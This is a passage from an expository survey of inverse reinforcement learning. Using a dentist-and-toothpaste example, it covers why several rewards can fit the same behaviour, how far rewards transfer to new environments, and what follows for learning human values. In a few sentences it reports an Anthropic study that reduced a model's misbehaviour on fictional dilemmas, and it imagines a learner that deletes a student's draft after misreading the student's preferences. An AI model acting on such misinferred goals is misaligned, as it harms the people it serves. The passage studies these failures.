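$$\frac{J^{\star}}{\max\{J^{\star} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}},$$

where $J^{\star}$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the score is 5. For the expert datasets of the hopper and the walker, the score was infinite for one algorithm, because even its worst agent reached the estimated best return. The main score tables for Offline ML-IRL and OffSim compare algorithms with each other and do not include this control.

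### What adversarial training recovers at its best

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to separate the reward from potential shaping during training. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the expert has the form

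$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{where } f = g(s) + \beta h(s') - h(s).$$

The hope is that $g$ will turn out to be the reward and that $h$ will absorb the shaping.

Kang works out what happens if training succeeds completely. The policy then matches the expert's policy $\pi^E$, so the classifier can do no better than answer one half every time. By the formula, this requires $e^{f} = \pi^E(a \mid s)$, and therefore

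$$f = \log \pi^E(a \mid s).$$

So the ideal solution recovers only the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy, which behavioural cloning also estimates. This log-probability has no finite value for an action the expert never takes.

To get from this log-probability to a reward, Kang shows that four conditions are needed:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If $g$ could also depend on the action, any potential could move between $g$ and $h$ without changing $f$.
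- **Each action has one certain outcome.** With random outcomes, $f$ varies with the state that happens to come next, whereas the log-probability does not.
- **The transitions connect the states.** Chains of links must connect all the states, as in the earlier result on state-only rewards, and every state must be able to follow some other state or itself. Otherwise, $h$ can shift by different amounts in different parts of the environment.
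- **Training reaches the ideal solution exactly.** If it stops short, $f$ partly reflects the unfinished policy.

When all four conditions hold, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. The dentist example fails the first condition because the visit itself is unpleasant, and it fails the third because no state leads back to the start. The method also needs new trials with each intermediate policy, so it cannot run on fixed records alone.

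### Rules for choosing one reward

An algorithm that outputs a single reward needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods choose one arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward, without estimating how serious a mistake could be. The rule may also be implicit in a technical detail. IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that can work offline, maximises an objective with a term that penalises large rewards. Kang shows that potential shaping leaves the rest of the objective unchanged, so this penalty alone determines which of the rewards that differ only by shaping is selected.

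We can compare several explicit rules by their forecasts for the toothpaste, assuming the observer knows that staying home used to cause toothache.

Maximum-margin rules select the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. In the dentist example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, that reward is 1 for the visit and for health, and −1 for staying home and for toothache. With the toothpaste, going to the dentist totals 2 and staying home totals 0, so this reward predicts that the person will still go.

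A second option is to choose the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so Lazzati and Metelli can find this policy by planning with the average of the set, called the centroid. For a deterministic expert, the centroid gives reward only for copying the expert, so this method also predicts that the person will keep going when the real person would stop.

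The worst-case rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* chooses a policy for a new transition model $p'$ by solving

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r} \; \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; r, p') - J(\pi; r, p')\Big],$$

where $r$ ranges over the rewards between 0 and 1 that fit. With the toothpaste, everyone will be healthy, so only the difference between the visit and staying home matters. Some fitting rewards make the visit worse by 1, and others make it better by 1. An agent that visits with probability $x$ could lose $x$ in the first case and $1-x$ in the second, so the best choice is to toss a coin. This limits the loss to 0.5.

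Lazzati and Metelli call this guaranteed limit the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. An observer with no records would also toss a coin and have the same limit of 0.5. By this standard, the appointment records are worthless for the toothpaste forecast, even when the observer knows the old environment perfectly. The worst-case rule makes this clearer than the other two do, but it can be too cautious and is hard to optimise in large problems.

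The rewards that fit the demonstrations all have a shortfall of zero, so the compatibility measure described earlier cannot be used to choose between them. The other rules choose by adding a preference. For example, switching from the centroid rule to the worst-case rule changes the recommendation from always going to going half the time, even though the evidence about the person is the same.

### An error that more data cannot remove

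Even in the original environment, a learner can fall short of the expert if its action probabilities depend only on estimated values, as in the soft-optimal formula. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) studies such learners. They give equal probability to actions with equal values, even if the expert always takes one of them.

Suppose two dentists are equally good, and the person always goes to the first. At the second dentist's building, only one of two doors leads to treatment. The person knows which one but never goes there, so the records do not show it. If treatment is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, both dentists have a value of 1 for the person. The learner goes to the second dentist half the time and then picks the wrong door half the time, so it loses 1/4 on average. More records of visits to the first dentist would not reduce this loss.

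Viano and colleagues prove that this can happen with only three states, two stages and no randomness in the environment. They construct two environments and give the learner just two candidate value functions, including the expert's. Any offline learner of this kind has an expected loss of at least 1/4 in one of the two environments, no matter how many expert trajectories it gets.

The theorem shows a loss in return, so it adds to the results on identifying the reward. A policy that cloned the expert would avoid this loss by always going to the first dentist. Data covering the second building would also help, as would asking the expert what to do there. OffSim's penalty for departing from the expert's actions would break the tie in favour of the first dentist. This suggests that some reward-based methods work partly because they also imitate the expert.

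### Moving a reward to a new environment

Some recent work does evaluate rewards under changed transitions. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from an expert in one environment and use it to plan in another. They assume that:

- the true reward is the same in both environments;
- the expert is soft-optimal and takes every action with positive probability;
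- the observer fixes the average reward of some policy in each state, as in the known-action normalisation;
- the observer has transition data from both environments, with enough coverage.

Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together instead of estimating the reward first and then planning with it. In the two-step approach, any error left over from fitting the reward carries over into the planning. Solving the equations together cancels the effect of this error to a first approximation, but errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

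The test of both approaches used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The second environment differed from the first in how patients' conditions change. With 2,500 expert episodes from the first environment and 25,000 episodes from the second, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the second environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy's shortfall fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.168.

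The paper uses "no treatment" as the action with a known reward. It says it covers what happens after someone has chosen one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, not how to resolve the ambiguity. If that choice is wrong, a better estimator will transfer the wrong reward more accurately. The method also doesn't apply to a deterministic expert, because it uses the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

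### A test of whether the reward was recovered

A convincing test would change the transitions and retrain:

1. Learn a reward from records in the first environment, then freeze it.
2. Change the transitions so that the expert's old policy is no longer optimal under the true reward.
3. Train a new agent on the frozen reward in the changed environment. Let it try every action and leave out any penalty for departing from the expert, so that neither pessimism nor copying can determine the result.
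4. Measure the agent's shortfall under the true reward, and compare it with those of a clone and of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards.

In the dentist example, introducing the toothpaste is such a change, but it is not enough on its own. A reward with a penalty of 0.1 for the visit and a benefit of 3 for health would also pass, because any penalty for the visit would do. The experimenter can catch this error by varying how well the toothpaste works. If people who stay home still get toothache one time in five, staying home is worth $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ under the true reward, while going to the dentist is worth 2. An agent that puts the penalty at 0.1 values the visit at 2.9, so it wrongly goes to the dentist.

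## What follows for learning human values from behaviour?

Some researchers hope that machines can learn what people value from their behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates this aim from imitation, where a reward only has to help a machine copy the expert. A reward for visiting the dentist is good enough for imitation, but it could do harm in a machine that acts for people in new circumstances, because the machine would keep booking visits that nobody wants.

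The "bitter lesson" of Lazzati and colleagues suggests a pessimistic argument. People act in regular ways, and records of their actions do not show what the alternatives would have led to. A learner that wants to be certain will therefore treat every unpleasant means to an end as at least as pleasant as the alternatives. The argument has four premises:

- The person acts optimally for some reward.
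- The person always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The learner knows nothing about where the rejected actions lead.
- The learner accepts only rewards that are certain to fit.

A learner can settle for a plausible reward instead of identifying the true one, but it then needs a rule for choosing among the plausible rewards. Even when the learner had full knowledge of the environment, the maximum-margin and centroid rules both produced a reward under which the person likes going to the dentist.

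### Which behaviour fits the premises?

Some human behaviour is as regular as the dentist example, and some is not.

| Behaviour | Does the person vary? | Where could the learner see the alternative? | Does the pessimistic argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon scrubs before every operation | No | Nowhere in surgeons' records | Yes |
| A commuter takes the same road every day | No | In other drivers' trips | No |
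| A shopper buys different fruit each week | Yes | In the shopper's own records | No |
| A diner always orders the same dessert | No | Nowhere, but little follows from the choice | Yes, but the conclusion is true |

The surgeon is the worrying case. Every reward function that is certain to fit the surgeon's behaviour rewards scrubbing itself at least as much as going straight to the operating table. A machine trained on such a reward would have no incentive to stop scrubbing if someone invented a coating that made it unnecessary. Pooling the records of many surgeons would not help, because they all scrub. In general, the more widely people agree that something is unacceptable, the less we can learn from their records about what happens when someone does it.

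Travel is a more favourable case, because the road network is public and different drivers take different roads. Even so, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences". One difficulty is that analysts do not observe which routes a traveller considered. A commuter who never uses a back road may not know that it exists, but the theory still treats it as a rejected option. A flexible reward can then represent this ignorance as a dislike of back roads. Tran and colleagues also find little evidence so far from actual interventions, such as a new toll or a closed road, which would test whether a fitted reward predicts how travellers respond.

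### A learner that already knows about toothache

A machine can also learn about the world from sources other than the person it watches. Medical textbooks describe what happens to neglected teeth, so a learner trained on them would roughly know the consequences of staying home before it observed any appointments. The third premise would then be false, so Proposition 8.1 would no longer apply.

Rough knowledge of the consequences of actions is enough. A learner that knows only that neglecting teeth usually causes toothache can be certain that the true reward behind dentist visits is consistent with the observed behaviour.

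The reply is good, and it limits the pessimistic argument to learners with narrow data. But it doesn't resolve the older problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour even when the environment is known. A learner can't tell from textbooks on teeth whether this person dreads or enjoys visiting the dentist, so it still can't settle the toothpaste forecast.

Broad knowledge could also include facts about people, for example that most dislike dental treatment. Such knowledge would help with the forecast, but it is evidence about rewards rather than the environment, and it has to come from somewhere other than the appointment records. It could also be wrong about an unusual patient.

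### The person may not know what the learner knows

People choose by the consequences they expect, which may differ from the actual ones. Let $\hat q$ be the probability of toothache that the person expects after staying home. For a soft-optimal person at temperature 1, the log-odds of a visit are

$$\hat q\, b - c,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of health and $c$ is the cost of a visit, as before. Suppose that staying home always leads to toothache, but the person believes that the risk is only one half. With the true values of $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the log-odds are 0.5, so the person keeps 62 per cent of their appointments. An observer who knows that $c = 1$, and assumes that the person knows the true risk, concludes that $b = 1.5$. The person cares about health twice as much as that, but underestimates the danger.

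The records depend only on the product of $\hat q$ and $b$, so we cannot use them to distinguish the two explanations. Rawat and Rust make the general point by counting unknowns. In the earlier problem with ten states and four actions, the choices already did not determine the reward, and the person's beliefs about transitions add 360 more unknowns.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point out that algorithms that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating a transition model, also make it implicitly.

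The assumption can be reversed when the reward is known. In a 2025 study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues took the server's reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They could then estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. They attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. The method works because the rules of tennis leave little doubt about what the server wants, whereas no comparable rule exists for what a dental patient wants.

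An observer who can intervene could tell the patient the true risk and watch. If the patient believes it and starts keeping 88 per cent of their appointments, the earlier absences came from a false belief. If nothing changes, either the patient cares less about health or they did not believe the observer. The toothpaste forecast also depends on belief, since someone who dreads the dentist will keep going until they believe the toothpaste works.

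### Any reward fits some way of planning

Besides holding false beliefs, people miscalculate, forget and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how well people plan. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is a function that turns any reward into a policy, including all the mistakes the person makes on the way. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if

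$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and the expert's deterministic policy. This is the familiar setting, except that the expert does not have to be optimal.

Without that assumption, every reward is compatible with $\pi$, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The table gives some compatible pairs of planner and reward for the person who always goes to the dentist.

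| Planner | Reward | Why the person goes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | True reward | Going totals 2, staying home totals 0 |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | The planner always chooses the visit |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for the visit, 0 otherwise | The visit brings more at once |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for the visit, 0 otherwise | The visit brings less at once |
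| Minimises the total | Negated true reward | Going totals −2, staying home totals 0 |

The last row is the fully reversed pair. It describes someone who enjoys the dentist's chair, hates being healthy and always chooses what serves them worst. Minimising a negated reward is the same as maximising the original, so this person makes the same choices as the real person in every environment. Watching someone in several towns narrowed down the reward of an optimal expert, but it cannot distinguish the two.

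A machine that cannot rule out any reward also cannot act safely on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result of Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for any policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. In the toothpaste example, the coin toss has a worst-case loss of exactly half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

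The compatible pairs above look contrived, so one might hope to rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists routinely do when two theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument against the hope has two parts. The first concerns the three pairs in the middle of the table, which they call degenerate.

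1. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the one we would consider correct. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces the policy $\pi$, and this step adds very little to the program.
2. Each degenerate pair can be built from $\pi$ by another short step, such as "pay 1 for whatever $\pi$ does".
3. Hence, for some small constant $k$,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(p,R) + k \qquad \text{for every compatible pair } (p,R).$$

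No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than a degenerate one. The shortest program for a degenerate pair can contain the true planner and the true reward, use them to compute the policy, and label the result as the "reward", so it does not have to list the actions. This is consistent with Ng and Russell's remark that a reward is often far more compact than a list of actions.

Adding two minus signs to a program for $(p, R)$ turns it into a program for the reversed pair, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Any remaining difference depends on the programming language, not on what the person wants.

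Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the other two results. Those results also rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description.

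Simplicity alone therefore does not justify the ordinary reading of the dentist's patient. We all accept that reading because we assume people usually do what is roughly good for them by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They do not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a machine could be given.

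### Learning how people go wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how much a few such assumptions help. It begins with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. This is similar to the dentist mistake, but it comes from a wrong model of the person rather than from missing data about the environment.

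Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **The observer knows the person's reward in some tasks.** A neural network first learns how the person turns those rewards into actions. The observer then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in other tasks.
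- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate an optimal agent on simulated tasks. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Either assumption can exclude the reversed pair. For example, if we know that someone wants money and we see them choose the larger of two payments, they cannot be minimising their reward in that task. If they plan the same way about their teeth, they are not minimising their reward there either.

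The experiments used 14 by 14 mazes and twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some were optimal, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of them also made random errors. The table shows the true reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that an agent earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average of all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal apart from random errors |
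|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Network that assumes random errors | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming a fixed one. But an exact planner whose assumption was correct did much better than any network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

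The third row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without an assumption connecting the planner to the person's interests, the method inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the mazes and kept the rewards, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Presumably the network had learned to use its "rewards" in a way that helped it predict actions but did not match what the demonstrator wanted. Accurate predictions in new environments are therefore not enough to show that a learner has found the reward, or that an agent optimising the inferred reward would serve the person well.

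The mazes do not test the dentist problem itself, because the rewards depended only on the square and could not represent an unpleasant action. The demonstrators were also simulated, and real people may have different biases in different kinds of task. That would violate the assumption that all the methods for learning a planner share.

### When mistakes are informative

Human error can make a reward easier to learn. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of bias in small random environments and computed exactly how much an observer who knew the bias could learn about each demonstrator's reward. For seven of the eight kinds, some strength of the bias made the demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently.

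In the dentist example, suppose a shortsighted person counts future health at only a quarter of its value. For them, a visit is worth $-1 + 0.25 \times 3 = -0.25$, so they stay home. An observer who knows about the shortsightedness can infer that $c \ge 0.25\,b$. If the observer also knows that the person values health, they can conclude that the visit is unpleasant. They could not conclude this from the records of a rational person who always goes.

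An observer who assumes the same person is rational wrongly infers that $c \ge b$, meaning that health is not worth a visit. Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased demonstrators as rational people who make random errors sometimes led to worse inferences than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the observer's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming random errors.

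Researchers used simulations because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward. They could ask people what they want, but could not tell if they had misunderstood how biases affect the answers.

### How accurate does the model of behaviour have to be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) first studied when an imperfect model still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies in the original environment.

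One standard model resembles the soft-optimal one but uses the Q-values of an agent who will act optimally later. It tolerates a wide range of errors, recovering the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. In the dentist example, the learner gets the sign of $b - c$ right whether the person keeps 60 or 99 per cent of their appointments. The model that assumes a perfectly optimal person tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

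In those results, any difference in the optimal policies counts as a failure. The 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result, although the 2022 paper suggests that it would presumably give one. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, scale what is left to the same length, and halve the distance between the results. For all the standard models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transitions can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, an angle of at least 60 degrees.

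This happens because large rewards can almost cancel. Suppose the visit is worth −100 and health is worth 101. The person goes, because the total is 1. An observer who wrongly thinks that the person discounts future health by 1 per cent computes $-100 + 0.99 \times 101 = -0.01$ and expects them to stay home. The observer therefore rules out the true reward and has to choose a different one.

A second theorem shows that in every model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, rewards that rank two actions in opposite ways can produce almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. At temperature 1, for example, a person for whom visiting is better by 0.01 visits 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person for whom it is worse by 0.01 visits 49.75 per cent of the time. It would take a very long record to tell them apart.

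These results are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they are less alarming than they first appear. With the original dentist reward, a 1 per cent error in the discount factor changes the total for a visit from 2 to 1.97, and the forecast stays the same. The person who is almost indifferent also loses very little if a machine makes the wrong choice for them, although the distance measure counts this as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of the negative results, if the true reward is within the limits. But published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer of real people should expect errors much larger than 1 per cent. Errors in the temperature do not affect the inferred ranking of policies.

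### Asking instead of watching

Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other sources of data. They cite Ibarz and colleagues, who in 2018 trained agents to play Atari games using both demonstrations and people's comparisons of short clips.

Asking the person to compare options can supply the number missing from the appointment records. The observer could ask whether they would rather spend an hour at the dentist or at home if their teeth would be equally healthy either way. Because the consequences are the same, the answer gives the sign of $c$, even though the toothpaste doesn't exist. Asking how much money would make up for the visit, and how much would make up for a toothache, gives the sizes of $c$ and $b$ in the same units.

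Answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. A person who reversed every answer would look the same as an honest person with the opposite reward. More realistically, the order of the questions can change what people say, and some people change their minds about a choice after hearing an argument. Direct questions still have an advantage, because assuming that a person can report one preference honestly is more modest than assuming that they plan their whole life well.

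Corrections provide evidence where the learner is wrong. Suppose an assistant keeps booking appointments after the toothpaste has made them unnecessary, and the person cancels them. The person's health is now the same with or without the visits, so the cancellations suggest that the visits are unpleasant, although the person might also have been busy. The assistant has to make the mistake before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable for an appointment but not for something irreversible.

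Someone who says they go to the dentist only to avoid toothache is telling the listener that the visit is a means to an end and that they would stop going if the risk disappeared. This does not show how much they dislike the visit, and people can be mistaken about their own motives. But many such explanations already exist in writing, so a learner restricted to old records could use them if those records included text as well as actions.

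Developers also use reasons to train current AI systems. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older versions of Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not in separate audits. The researchers were studying how trained behaviour generalises to new situations, not inferring a reward from human actions, so their results are not evidence about whether such a reward is identifiable.

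### Teaching on purpose

Most of this theory assumes that the expert acts as if unobserved. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows it. They prove that the person's best strategy is sometimes to act differently from how they would act alone, because a less rewarding action can teach the robot more. In a simulated grid, for example, a person acting alone would go straight to the best area and stay there, while a better teacher would also visit a second good area so that the robot learns about both.

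The dentist's patient could do something similar. Suppose the dentist offers a gas that removes all the discomfort, for a fee worth 1.2 to the patient. A visit with gas is worth $3 - 1.2 = 1.8$, against 2 without it, so a patient acting alone never pays for gas. But suppose an assistant will soon take over the bookings, and the patient wants it to know that the visits are unpleasant. Buying the gas once leaves the patient 0.2 worse off. Someone who enjoyed the visits would have no reason to buy it, so the assistant learns that it should stop booking visits if they become unnecessary. Each unnecessary visit it avoids spares the patient discomfort worth 1.

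The lesson works properly only if the assistant treats the patient's behaviour as a lesson. If it assumes that the patient is doing what is best for themselves that day, it will infer that the discomfort is at least 1.2, when it is really 1. This error could matter if the toothpaste failed 35 per cent of the time. Staying home would then be worth $0.65 \times 3 = 1.95$ and a visit would still be worth 2, so the patient should keep going. An assistant that put the discomfort at 1.2 would value the visit at only 1.8 and stop booking.
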